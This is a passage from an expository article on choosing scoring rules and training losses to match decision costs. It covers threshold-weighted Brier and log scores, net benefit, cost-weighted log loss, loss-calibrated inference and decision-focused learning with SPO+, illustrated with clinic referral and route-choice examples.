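If we call this common value w(p) and integrate, we get the two formulas above, apart from constants that do not affect the forecast. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of this result in 1966, and Schervish extended it in 1989 to scores with jumps. Accuracy, for example, puts all its weight on the threshold 0.5, and a test that deducts a fixed penalty for wrong answers puts all its weight on a different single threshold.

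### Where log loss puts its weight

The weight in log loss is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 12 at 1/11 and about 101 at 0.01. Adding up the weight over ranges of cost ratios shows the pattern more clearly.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Thresholds | Total weight in the Brier score | Total weight in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 to 10:1 | 0.5 to 0.091 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| 10:1 to 100:1 | 0.091 to 0.0099 | 0.16 | 2.30 |
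| 100:1 to 1,000:1 | 0.0099 to 0.0010 | 0.02 | 2.30 |

Log loss gives the same weight to every tenfold range of the cost ratio, without limit, whether misses or false alarms are worse. A developer who fits an emergency model by log loss therefore gives weight to hypothetical clinics that consider a needless trip a thousand times as bad as a missed heart attack. This broad coverage is useful if the model may serve users with extreme and unknown cost ratios, but most of it is useless to a clinic that knows its ratio is near 10:1.

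Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, interpret the weight as a population of users. In their example, a fisherman and a restaurant owner in a coastal town receive the same storm forecasts. The fisherman, who could lose his boat, stays ashore once the probability of a storm reaches 0.25, while the restaurant owner cuts staff only at 0.75. Choosing a score for fitting the forecast model means deciding how much weight to give each of them. The Brier score and log loss both weight thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 equally, and Elliott and colleagues see no general reason why a forecaster should want that symmetry.

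The weight also determines which of two wrong forecasts scores better. Suppose a patient's true risk is 0.10. Stating 0.02 or 0.18 adds the same 0.0064 to the expected Brier score, but the expected log loss rises by 0.084 for 0.02 and by only 0.025 for 0.18. For a clinic with a ratio of 10:1, log loss gives the larger penalty to the more harmful forecast, because the clinic would wrongly send the patient home at 0.02 but make the right decision at 0.18. A clinic with a ratio of 7:1 has a threshold of 0.125 and should send this patient home, so 0.18 is the forecast that would lead it to the wrong decision, even though log loss penalizes it less.

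Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that losses for forecasts of quantities have similar asymmetries. They compare two proper losses, log loss and the continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss, which adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the value be at most x?". Suppose the true distribution is normal with variance 1, and two forecasters have the right mean, but one doubles the variance and the other halves it. Doubling adds 0.097 to the expected log loss and halving adds 0.153, so the vaguer forecast scores better. Under CRP loss, doubling adds 0.020 and halving adds 0.014, so the narrower forecast scores better.

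Buchweitz and colleagues show that CRP loss penalises forecasts that are too wide more than those that are too narrow by the same factor, whatever the shape of the distribution. With log loss, the shape determines which error is penalised more. In forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and of retail sales, they found, as expected, that forecasters with unusually wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under log loss as under CRP loss. One Covid-19 model came sixth under log loss and second under CRP loss. Forecasters rarely know the true distribution, so the choice of score affects which of their errors are penalised least.

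### Two calibrated models in opposite orders

The weights can mislead a developer even when both models are calibrated. Suppose a clinic's patients fall into four groups of equal size.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Model C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Model D | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Model C does not separate the first two groups and predicts their average risk for both. Model D does the same with the last two groups, so both models are calibrated.

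| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.397 | 0.479 |
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.162 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| Cost per case at 10:1 | 0.65 | 0.455 |

C is better than D on all four standard measures, but a clinic that counts a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a needless trip would incur 43% more loss with C. All of C's estimates are above the clinic's referral threshold of 0.091, so it would refer everyone. With D it would send the first group home, which avoids 98 needless trips for every 2 missed emergencies.

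D leads to better decisions at thresholds between 0.02 and 0.18, or cost ratios from 49:1 down to about 4.6:1. C leads to better decisions between 0.30 and 0.90. At every other threshold, the two do equally well. Separating groups 1 and 2 improves D's log loss by 0.020, but failing to separate groups 3 and 4 worsens it by 0.103. The second difference is larger because those groups' risks are much further apart, even though log loss gives extra weight to low thresholds. That 0.103 doesn't matter to a clinic that would refer both groups anyway.

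Recalibration can't help here, because C gives both groups the same 0.10 and any recalibration would give them the same new value. The clinic needs a proper score weighted toward the decisions it has to make.

### Scoring only the plausible thresholds

The simplest choice is to give equal weight to every threshold between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and none to the rest. Flores and colleagues derive scores of this type for users who can name a plausible range of costs but no exact ratio. Let q̃ be the forecast after clipping, which means raising it to a if it is lower than a and reducing it to b if it is higher than b. With a weight of 2 inside the range, the integrals become

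$$\ell(q,1)=\int_{\tilde q}^{b}2(1-c)\,dc=(1-\tilde q)^2-(1-b)^2, \qquad \ell(q,0)=\int_a^{\tilde q}2c\,dc=\tilde q^{\,2}-a^2.$$

This is the ordinary Brier score of the clipped forecast, minus a term that depends only on the outcome. Dividing it by 2(b − a) gives the average decision loss over the range. Flores and colleagues leave the 2 out of their printed formula, although it appears in their proof, so their values are twice the average loss, which doesn't affect any ranking.

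For thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20 (cost ratios from 19:1 to 4:1), clipping turns model C's forecasts into 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, and model D's into 0.05, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.20. The average cost is 0.065 for C and 0.055 for D. The models now have the same forecasts for groups 3 and 4, so only groups 1 and 2 affect the comparison.

The clipped score is proper because the expected squared error is lowest when the clipped forecast is as close as possible to the true probability p, and forecasting p always achieves this. It isn't strictly proper. If a patient's true risk is 0.02 and the range starts at 0.05, any forecast from 0 to 0.05 gets the same score, since no user with a threshold in the range would act differently. The developer then can't tell from the score whether the model's 0.02 means 2% or 0.2%. If the clinic's cost ratio later rises to 100:1, it can't rely on forecasts below 0.05.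 A developer who wants some protection against this can add a small amount of ordinary log loss, because the sum of a proper score and a strictly proper one is strictly proper.

Clipping also works for log loss, where it averages evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio. Other statisticians prefer weights that rise and fall smoothly around a peak. In 2009, Hand proposed a curve centred on 0.5, and *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends choosing weights to match the clinical use and then checking how sensitive the results are to that choice. Flores and colleagues object that a smooth curve requires clinicians to state how tightly their costs cluster around the peak, which few could do. They think it is easier to get two limits from clinicians. However, limits create an abrupt cutoff. If the upper limit is 0.2, for example, a threshold of 0.19 counts fully and one of 0.21 not at all.

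Flores and colleagues tested the bounded scores on a decision whose threshold is disputed. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines and researchers have put the risk threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The comparison included two logistic regressions and two models built with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. One XGBoost model used an internal decision threshold of 2% during training.

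| | Logistic, without breast density | Logistic, with breast density | XGBoost | XGBoost, 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Log loss, thresholds 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model has the worst ordinary log loss, but it scores about 20% better than the others in the range that matters. It also has the best bounded Brier score. Its advantage probably doesn't come from ranking cases better, since both logistic models have a higher AUROC. The other three models tie to three digits, which suggests that they lead to nearly the same decisions throughout the range. Recalibrating them might have closed part of the gap. The result shows that the choice of score can reverse the ranking of models on real data, but it is weaker evidence that training with a 2% threshold produces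 a model that is more informative about low risks.

### Net benefit and the objection to the Brier score

Medical statisticians have their own method for the same problem. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 because discrimination and calibration don't directly measure clinical value, while a full decision analysis is too unwieldy for routine use. They start from the threshold t at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene, and use it twice, to decide whom the model would treat and to set the price of a false alarm:

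$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Here n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 1/11, t/(1 − t) is 0.1, so ten needless referrals cancel out one correct one. Model D has a net benefit of 0.3045 and model C has 0.285, a difference equivalent to finding about two more emergencies per 100 patients with no extra false alarms. Referring everyone without a model also scores 0.285, so C is useless to this clinic despite its AUROC of 0.86.

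A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. *Decision curve analysis* gives an example in which older measures conflict. Of two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy, one had a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist can't tell from either fact whether to use it. Net benefit combines both in a single measure of the value of the resulting decisions.

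At any one threshold, net benefit equals the share of patients with the condition minus the average decision cost, with a miss counted as 1, so it ranks models in the same order as the cost table. The disagreement with users of the Brier score is about averaging over thresholds. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared tests and models in four clinical scenarios and found that the Brier score ranked them inappropriately in each. They also object that its rankings can change with how common the disease is.

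Flores and colleagues reproduced one of these comparisons with a million simulated patients, 20% of whom had the disease. The part of it that concerns yes-or-no rules is the easiest to check:

| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Bounded Brier score, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
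| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The figures for the sensitive test correspond to catching 95% of cases and wrongly flagging half of the healthy patients. Its Brier score is worse than that of treating no one, which would leave every sick patient untreated. This is because a yes-or-no test counts as a forecast of 1 or 0, so its squared error equals its error rate, and the Brier score, like accuracy, counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. Under the bounded score, the sensitive test ranks first and treating no one ranks last.

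Flores and colleagues accept the objection to the ordinary Brier score but attribute the fault to its range of thresholds. Their bounded scores almost match the order given by net benefit at 5%. The one exception is treating everyone, which drops below the highly specific test because it does badly at thresholds nearer 20%. The rest of their simulation is less convincing. They label one probability model "well calibrated", but its Brier score is 0.17. A calibrated model could score no worse than 0.16 here, the score of a constant forecast of 0.20, so the label must be wrong.

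They also argue against averaging net benefit because it assigns the same value to a correctly treated patient at every threshold. Men considering prostate screening may value survival equally but differ in how much they mind the side effects of treatment, and those who mind them more gain less from the same treatment. The practical difference is small at low thresholds. Averaging net benefit is equivalent to weighting each threshold c by 1/(1 − c) instead of weighting all thresholds equally, and between 5% and 20% that weight rises only from 1.05 to 1.25.

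*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) extends the critics' argument to the F score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that a test flags. In a cancer example where missing a tumour can be fatal, the usual version of the F score was highest for a more specific test, while net benefit was highest for the most sensitive one. Both sides of the dispute therefore want evaluation to reflect the consequences of errors. Net benefit is enough when a clinic knows its threshold, or when one model is better across the whole plausible range of thresholds. If the clinic doesn't know its threshold and the models' net benefit curves cross within that range, it needs some way to average net benefit over the range.

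Few machine-learning researchers use either method. In the conference survey by Flores and colleagues, fewer than 15% of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported a proper score. At the health conference, AUROC was the most common measure. Hand showed in 2009 that for a calibrated model, AUROC also reflects an average of decision costs, with the thresholds drawn from the model's own predictions. AUROC therefore compares two models with different predictions at different cost ratios, which no clinician chose. Flores and colleagues would keep AUROC for cases where a hospital has a limited but still unknown number of places, such as intensive-care beds.

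### When the condition becomes more or less common

A range of thresholds can also represent uncertainty about how common the condition will be. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider models that are tested on one population and used on another. They assume that sick patients look the same in both populations, as do healthy ones, and that only the proportions differ. A forecast can then be corrected with Bayes' rule, by multiplying its odds by the new odds of the condition and dividing by the old ones. If a heatwave raises the clinic's emergencies from 12% to 24% of patients, a forecast of 0.06 becomes 0.13, which is above the 10:1 threshold.

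The clinic could instead leave the forecasts unchanged and lower its threshold from 0.091 to 0.041. If emergencies fell to 6%, it would raise the threshold to 0.18. A clinic that doesn't know whether the rate will be 6% or 24% therefore doesn't know where between 0.041 and 0.18 to set its threshold, even though the cost ratio stays the same.

Flores and colleagues use this equivalence to build an adjusted log score. They fix the cost ratio and ask for the lowest and highest plausible rates of the condition. The score reweights the test cases so that each class counts in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cases with the condition make up 10/11 of the total weight. The score then adjusts the forecasts to match the new weights, clips them to limits set by the two rates, and takes the log loss. The result measures average net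 benefit over the range of rates, in units of true positives. They average evenly over the logarithm of the odds because rates can differ by orders of magnitude between populations. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000.

One example applies the approach to a public sample of intensive-care records, using an established severity score to predict deaths in hospital. As measured by AUROC, the model ranked risk better among African American patients than among Caucasian patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. With both effects in the same units, a hospital can see how much of the benefit of better ranking the miscalibration offsets. The sample is too small to support conclusions about the severity score itself, since only about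 a tenth of the patients were African American and about a tenth of all patients died.

The method fails if the patients themselves change. A heatwave that brings in many people with mild heatstroke changes what a typical emergency looks like, and no adjustment for frequency would correct the forecasts. Flores and colleagues also found that letting the costs and the rate vary at the same time produces formulas that are too hard for most users to understand.

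### Fitting a model with the chosen weight

Bounded scores are mainly used to choose between finished models, but a developer can also use a weighted score as the training loss. If the family of models contains the true probabilities, every strictly proper score leads to the same model in large samples, because each is lowest at those probabilities. Log loss is then the most efficient choice. The weight matters when the family is too simple to contain the true probabilities.

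Elliott and colleagues simulated data whose true log-odds included a cubic term that the fitted model left out. When the predictor was spread evenly around zero, log loss and the other scores they tried gave almost identical fits. When it ran from −1 to 4, the fitted slope was 0.60 with log loss and 0.51 with the Brier score. The choice between log loss and other common symmetric scores changed the action in about 15% of cases at some high thresholds, but hardly mattered at a threshold of 0.6.

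Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, call the deliberate choice of weight "tailoring". They use a family of weights of the form

$$w(c)=c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}.$$

Setting α and β to 0 gives log loss, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score up to a factor of 2. Larger values concentrate the weight around α/(α + β), so a developer can set that ratio to the threshold of interest and then scale up α and β together to narrow the peak.

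To show what this can achieve, they recreated an example by Hand and Vinciotti in which the true probability rises like a spiral staircase around one corner of a square. Every boundary between "act" and "don't act" is a straight line from that corner, but the lines for different thresholds point in different directions. A logistic regression produces only parallel boundaries. Fitting one by log loss to 4,000 simulated cases gave a compromise whose boundary at 0.3 ran almost parallel to the one at 0.5. With the weight concentrated around 0.3, the same type of model came close to the true boundary there. Its boundaries at other thresholds are wrong, so each threshold needs its own fit.

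The gain on real data was smaller. Buja and colleagues used records of 724 people from a standard diabetes dataset, splitting them at random into training and test sets 400 times. They fitted half of the splits by log loss and half with a weight centred on a threshold of 0.9, which suits a user for whom false alarms are nine times as bad as misses. The tailored fits had clearly lower weighted error at a threshold of 0.95. At 0.9 the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and at 0.5 the tailored fits did slightly worse.

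Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help simple models most, because flexible ones can approximate the true probabilities closely enough to work well at many thresholds. They make this point about boosting, which builds a classifier from many weak rules. Its usual loss gives even more weight to extreme thresholds than log loss does, and they think boosting succeeds despite this because its models are so flexible.

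Tailoring can also make fitting harder. For a logistic regression, log loss is convex, so an optimiser that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. The Brier score is not convex for this model, and neither are the losses in the family whose weights peak around a chosen threshold. Buja and colleagues argue that the fits can still be stable, especially if the developer shrinks the model's coefficients slightly to prevent overconfident predictions. The loss of convexity matters less for neural networks, whose training losses are already non-convex.

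Narrowing the peak to a single threshold turns the score into the loss from the decision itself. That loss jumps when a forecast crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in the model's parameters usually doesn't affect it, and an optimiser has no gradient to follow.

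## The case for training directly on the cost of decisions

A clinic could choose a model without scoring rules by adding up what its referrals would have cost on past patients under each candidate model and keeping the one with the lowest total. That total is flat almost everywhere, so training on it takes some mathematical work. The argument for doing that work is that models are limited, that the training loss determines where a limited model goes wrong, and that only the resulting decisions matter.

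### Why a limited model might need the costs

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) prove in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that if the family of models contains the true probabilities, fitting by log loss and then adjusting the decision threshold to the costs gives the lowest possible cost in large samples, whatever the cost ratio. Training on costs can therefore help in the long run only if the model is limited. Many models are limited in practice. Hospitals like short scoring formulas that staff can check by hand, and even a flexible model has to learn about rare illnesses from few patients.

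The best model of a limited form can depend heavily on how bad each kind of error is. Dmochowski and colleagues simulate cases with two measurements, in which the cases that need action vary more on the first measurement and the others vary more on the second. If false alarms are far worse than misses, the best straight-line rule acts only when the first measurement is very high. If misses are far worse, the best rule acts unless the second measurement is very high. These two boundaries are at right angles. Log loss gives a single boundary at 45 degrees, and changing the threshold shifts that boundary without changing its angle.

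A model can also predict well and still lead to bad choices. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes a driver choosing between a route with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on a measured condition x, such as the weather. A straight line fitted by least squares follows the observed costs closely, but it puts the switch between routes at x = 4 when it should be near 1. The driver then takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. A line that fits the data much worse but crosses the fixed cost near x = 1 gives nearly perfect choices. Liu adds that the driver should collect more data near x = 1, because observations above 4 mostly improve predictions for trips where the choice is already clear.

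The claim that only the decision matters is the easiest to dispute. A hospital may use one risk estimate to choose a ward, schedule a scan and explain the situation to the patient. The reason to train a model for one use gets weaker as its predictions are put to more uses.

### Weighting the log loss

The simplest way to bring costs into training is to multiply the log loss on every emergency by a weight w, usually the cost ratio. For patients with a true risk of p, the expected loss from an output of q is

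$$-w\,p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Its slope is zero when wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which gives

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

The output q reaches 1/2 when wp = 1 − p, or p = 1/(1 + w). A clinic that refers patients whenever q is at least 1/2 therefore uses the correct threshold for p, which is 1/11 when w = 10, but q is no longer the probability of an emergency.

| True probability p | Output q at w = 10 |
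|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.345 |
| 0.091 | 0.500 |
| 0.10 | 0.526 |
| 0.50 | 0.909 |

A developer who forgets this can count the costs twice, by training with a weight of 10 and then applying the threshold of 1/11 to q. The clinic would then refer everyone with a true risk above 1/101, as if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Among 1,000 patients with a risk of 0.02, it would make 980 needless referrals to avoid 20 misses, at a cost of 980 instead of the 200 from referring none of them.

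The distortion is reversible. The weight multiplies the odds by w, so dividing the odds of q by w recovers p:

$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}.$$

If a logistic regression can represent the true probabilities, giving positive cases a weight of 10 adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 to the intercept and leaves the other coefficients unchanged in large samples. The developer could get the same decisions by moving the threshold instead.

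In a limited model, weighting changes the fit itself. If we convert q back to p, the weighted log loss becomes a proper score. Its weight at each threshold c is the weight from ordinary log loss multiplied by w/(1 + (w − 1)c). At w = 10, this factor is 5.5 at the clinic's threshold of 1/11, but 9.2 at a threshold of 0.01. Weighting therefore makes the fit more accurate at low risks in general, not specifically near the clinic's threshold.

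Weighted log loss is convex for a logistic regression, which is partly why Dmochowski and colleagues recommend it. They also show that it is an upper bound on the decision cost. The bound holds with base-2 logarithms because if an emergency gets an output below 1/2, the clinic misses it and loses w, while the weighted loss is w times a number greater than 1. Lowering the weighted loss therefore lowers the bound, although a few confident errors can keep it far above the decision cost.

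Developers can get a similar effect by changing the mix of training cases. Elkan gives the general formula, which at a cost ratio of 10:1 means keeping one non-emergency for every ten in the data. However, for the standard methods he examines, he recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. A naive Bayes classifier models each class separately, so a new mix changes only its estimate of how common each class is. A decision tree splits cases into groups using one question at a time, and the mix has little effect on which questions it uses.

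The weight can also differ between cases. In *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021) weight each case by how much worse the wrong decision would be than the right one. If a loan would lose the bank $20,000 on default and earn $2,000 if repaid, those two figures are the weights, and the bank should refuse once the chance of default reaches 1/11. They prove that a fit with these weights leads to the best decision for every applicant. But the proof allows the fitted function to take any shape, and a model that flexible could instead learn the probabilities first and then apply each applicant's threshold.

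Weighting also amplifies the effect of wrong labels. Multiplying a case's log loss by 10 has the same effect as adding nine copies of it to the data. If emergencies carry that weight and a clerk records a healthy patient as an emergency, the model has to fit ten such patients. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that this confuses how noisy the labels are with how much an error matters. They also describe developers who set weights by how rare each class is. If 1% of patients have emergencies, those weights imply a cost ratio of 99:1, which no clinician may have chosen.

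### Choosing an approximation with the decision in view

In principle, Bayesian methods keep costs separate from evidence. They start with a probability distribution over the unknowns and update it on the data to get a posterior distribution. Given the exact posterior, a user can choose the action with the lowest expected cost under any cost table. But for most large models, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so statisticians approximate it with a simpler distribution, often by minimising a Kullback-Leibler divergence.

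Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, point out that an approximation can be good overall but poor where the decision depends on it. Their example is a nuclear plant of unknown temperature, which melts down if the operator keeps it running above a critical temperature. Suppose, for illustration, that the posterior has two narrow peaks, with a 95% chance that the temperature is around 300 degrees and a 5% chance that it is around 340. Each peak has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the critical temperature is 335. A meltdown carries a loss of 1,000 and a shutdown a loss of 1, so the operator should shut down if the chance of overheating is above 0.001. The table compares the posterior with three normal distributions that might replace it.

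| Distribution | Chance of overheating | Expected cost of running | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0.050 | 50 | Shut down |
| Normal, fitted to the main peak | almost 0 | almost 0 | Keep running |
| Normal, same mean and variance as the posterior | 0.0001 | 0.11 | Keep running |
| Normal, mean 302, standard deviation 12 | 0.003 | 3.0 | Shut down |

The first two approximations come from minimising the divergence in one direction or the other. The last one describes the temperature less well than the one above it, but it leads to the right decision. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore judge an approximation by the extra expected loss, under the true posterior, from acting on it. This extra loss is zero for the last distribution and about 49 for the other two. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is log loss, the measure equals the Kullback-Leibler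 divergence.

Computing this extra loss requires the true posterior, which is unknown. The practical algorithm instead alternates between two steps. It fits a simple distribution to the posterior after giving more weight to the states in which the current action turns out well, and then picks the best action for that distribution. In the example above, it would still pick keeping the plant running, because a narrow normal distribution on the main peak remains the closest fit whichever action the algorithm starts with. The algorithm therefore never takes the small peak into account.

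Cobb and colleagues adapt the idea to neural networks. They keep the ordinary log loss and, for each case, add the negative logarithm of the expected utility of the decision that currently looks best. In their example, a doctor classifies a patient as healthy, moderately diabetic or severely diabetic. Calling a severely ill patient healthy costs £100, and the opposite mistake costs £45. They convert these costs to utilities ranging from 0 for the worst mistake to 2 for a correct diagnosis.

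Suppose the true probabilities for a patient are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in that order. The expected costs of the three diagnoses are £35, £27 and £31.50, so "moderate" is best. The added term falls as the network moves probability toward the outcomes in which that diagnosis is right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the combined loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are 0.41, 0.42 and 0.17. The network then chooses the correct diagnosis but overstates the chance of moderate disease by 12 percentage points. No simple formula recovers the original probabilities, and a new cost table requires retraining. *Post-Hoc Loss-Calibration for Bayesian Neural Networks* avoids repeating the inference by correcting the predictions afterwards for the user's utilities, whichever approximation produced those predictions.

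### Decision regret and its missing gradient

Decision-focused learning goes further and drops the requirement that predictions be accurate. Operations researchers developed much of it for problems such as routing vehicles, where a model predicts the cost of each option and an optimiser picks the cheapest plan. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, train the model on what is now called decision regret. Let c be the list of actual costs, ĉ the predicted ones, and a*(ĉ) the plan that would be best if the predictions were right. The regret is

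$$c\cdot a^*(\hat c)\;-\;c\cdot a^*(c),$$

the actual cost of the chosen plan minus the actual cost of the best one.

Suppose route A will take 20 minutes and route B will take 22.

| Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Sum of squared errors | Route chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 21 | 5 | B | 2 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,844 | A | 0 |

The second model is wildly wrong about both journeys and makes the better choice.

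Regret is hard to use for improving the first model. Raising its prediction for B from 21 to 21.9 leaves the regret at 2, because the driver still takes B. Once the prediction passes 22, the regret drops to 0 and stays there. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The same happens with thousands of routes. Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues explain in *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) that the best plan for a linear cost always lies at one of a finite number of corners of the set of possible plans, so as the predictions change, it either stays the same or jumps to another corner. Searching for the lowest regret without a gradient isn't practical either. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that ordinary yes-or-no classification is a special case of this problem. Minimising the number of classification errors exactly is NP-hard for many types of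 model, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem.

One remedy is to smooth the decision. Capitaine and colleagues add a term to the optimiser's problem that keeps the plan away from the corners, so that it shifts gradually as the predictions change. With two routes, one version of this method splits the traffic between them. At a smoothing strength of 1, predictions of 22 minutes for A and 21 for B send 73% of drivers along B, and each extra minute in the prediction for B cuts the average journey by about 0.39 minutes at first. At a strength of 0.1, almost everyone takes B, as they would without smoothing, and the reduction falls to 0.0009 minutes. The developer therefore has to balance a useful gradient against a realistic decision. Reinforcement learning with penalties for wrong answers gets its gradient in a similar way, because the model samples its outputs at random during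 training.

Uncertainty about the costs can also smooth the loss. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) average the decision cost over a probability distribution of possible costs, which often gives a loss with a usable gradient. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, Komisarenko (2026) suggests basing that distribution on the opinions of domain experts. One family of the resulting losses is the same one Buja and colleagues use for tailoring, so a model trained with it still outputs probabilities.

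### A surrogate with a slope

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with a convex upper bound called SPO+, named after their paper, "Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'." We can derive it using the first model, which predicted 22 minutes for A and 21 for B when the actual times were 20 and 22.

Start with the regret, then subtract and add twice the predicted time of the chosen route:

$$\big[c\cdot a^*(\hat c)-2\hat c\cdot a^*(\hat c)\big]+2\hat c\cdot a^*(\hat c)-c\cdot a^*(c).$$

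The chosen route is B, so this is (22 − 42) + 42 − 20 = 2, the same as before.

The next step replaces the bracket with the largest value that any route would give it. Route A gives 20 − 44 = −24 and route B gives −20, so here the bracket stays at −20. In general, this step can raise the total but never lower it.

Finally, replace the predicted time of the chosen route in the middle term with the predicted time of the route that was actually faster. This can't lower the total either, because the driver chose the route with the shortest predicted time. The middle term goes from 42 to 44, and the total from 2 to 4. The result is

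$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_a\,(c-2\hat c)\cdot a\;+\;2\hat c\cdot a^*(c)\;-\;c\cdot a^*(c).$$

This is convex in the predictions because it is a maximum of straight lines plus another straight line. In this example it simplifies to max(0, 2 − 2m), where m is the predicted time for B minus the predicted time for A. It falls steadily as m rises and reaches zero at m = 1, when the model predicts that A is faster by half the true difference.

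The developer finds the gradient by running the optimiser on 2ĉ − c and comparing the result with the best actual route. Here 2ĉ − c is (24, 20), so the optimiser picks B, while the best actual route is A. The gradient is twice the difference between the two routes, or +2 for A's prediction and −2 for B's. A step of size 0.5 against the gradient lowers the prediction for A from 22 to 21 and raises the one for B from 21 to 22. The loss is now zero, and the driver takes A.

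The training problem remains convex when the prediction model is linear but not when it is a neural network, though the loss still gives a direction for adjusting the network's predictions. SPO+ is still used, for example in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026).

Minimising the SPO+ loss doesn't always minimise regret, because the loss is only an upper bound on it. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ leads to the best decisions, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model, if the actual costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average and that average has a single best plan. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) adds bounds on how much regret can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, least squares also leads to the best decisions, even without the symmetry, so the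 argument for SPO+ again depends on the model being limited.

The emergency clinic violates the symmetry condition badly. Let m be the predicted cost of not referring a patient minus the predicted cost of referring them. At a 10:1 cost ratio, SPO+ gives a loss of max(0, 10 − 2m) for a patient with an emergency and max(0, 1 + 2m) for one without. Between m = −0.5 and m = 5, raising m by 1 lowers the loss by 2 for each patient with an emergency and raises it by 2 for each patient without one. If 12% of similar patients have emergencies, the average loss is lowest at m = −0.5, and the clinic sends them all home. The same happens at any risk below 50%, which is the threshold for a 1:1 cost ratio, because the clinic's cost ratio affects where each loss reaches zero but not how steeply it falls. Least squares predicts an average difference of 0.12 × 10 − 0.88 = 0.32, so the clinic correctly refers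 the patients.

### What the predictions no longer mean

Multiplying every prediction by 3 doesn't change which route is fastest, so regret doesn't determine the scale of the predictions. In an example with 20 simulated trips, Elmachtoub and Grigas show two fitted lines that look nothing like the data but still lead to the right route every time. A driver could use these lines to choose a route, but not to predict when she would get home. The clinic would have a similar problem if it added its morning call-back, because it would probably have to retrain a model that had learned only to choose between referring patients and sending them home.

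Ignoring accuracy also wastes information. Liu notes that when the family of models includes the true one, training on regret learns more slowly than ordinary fitting. Least squares uses every recorded journey to estimate travel times, but regret changes only when a change in the predictions changes the route.

Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing regret with squared error to keep the predictions reasonable. *DFF* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a model trained for accuracy and lets decision-focused training adjust each prediction by at most a chosen percentage. The original model can be of any type, including decision trees, which have no gradient. With a limit of 5%, the predictions of 22 and 21 minutes can move as far as 20.9 and 22.05, enough for the driver to switch to route A. With a limit of 2%, they can only reach 21.56 and 21.42, so the driver still takes B.

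## When the training loss changes the decisions a model makes

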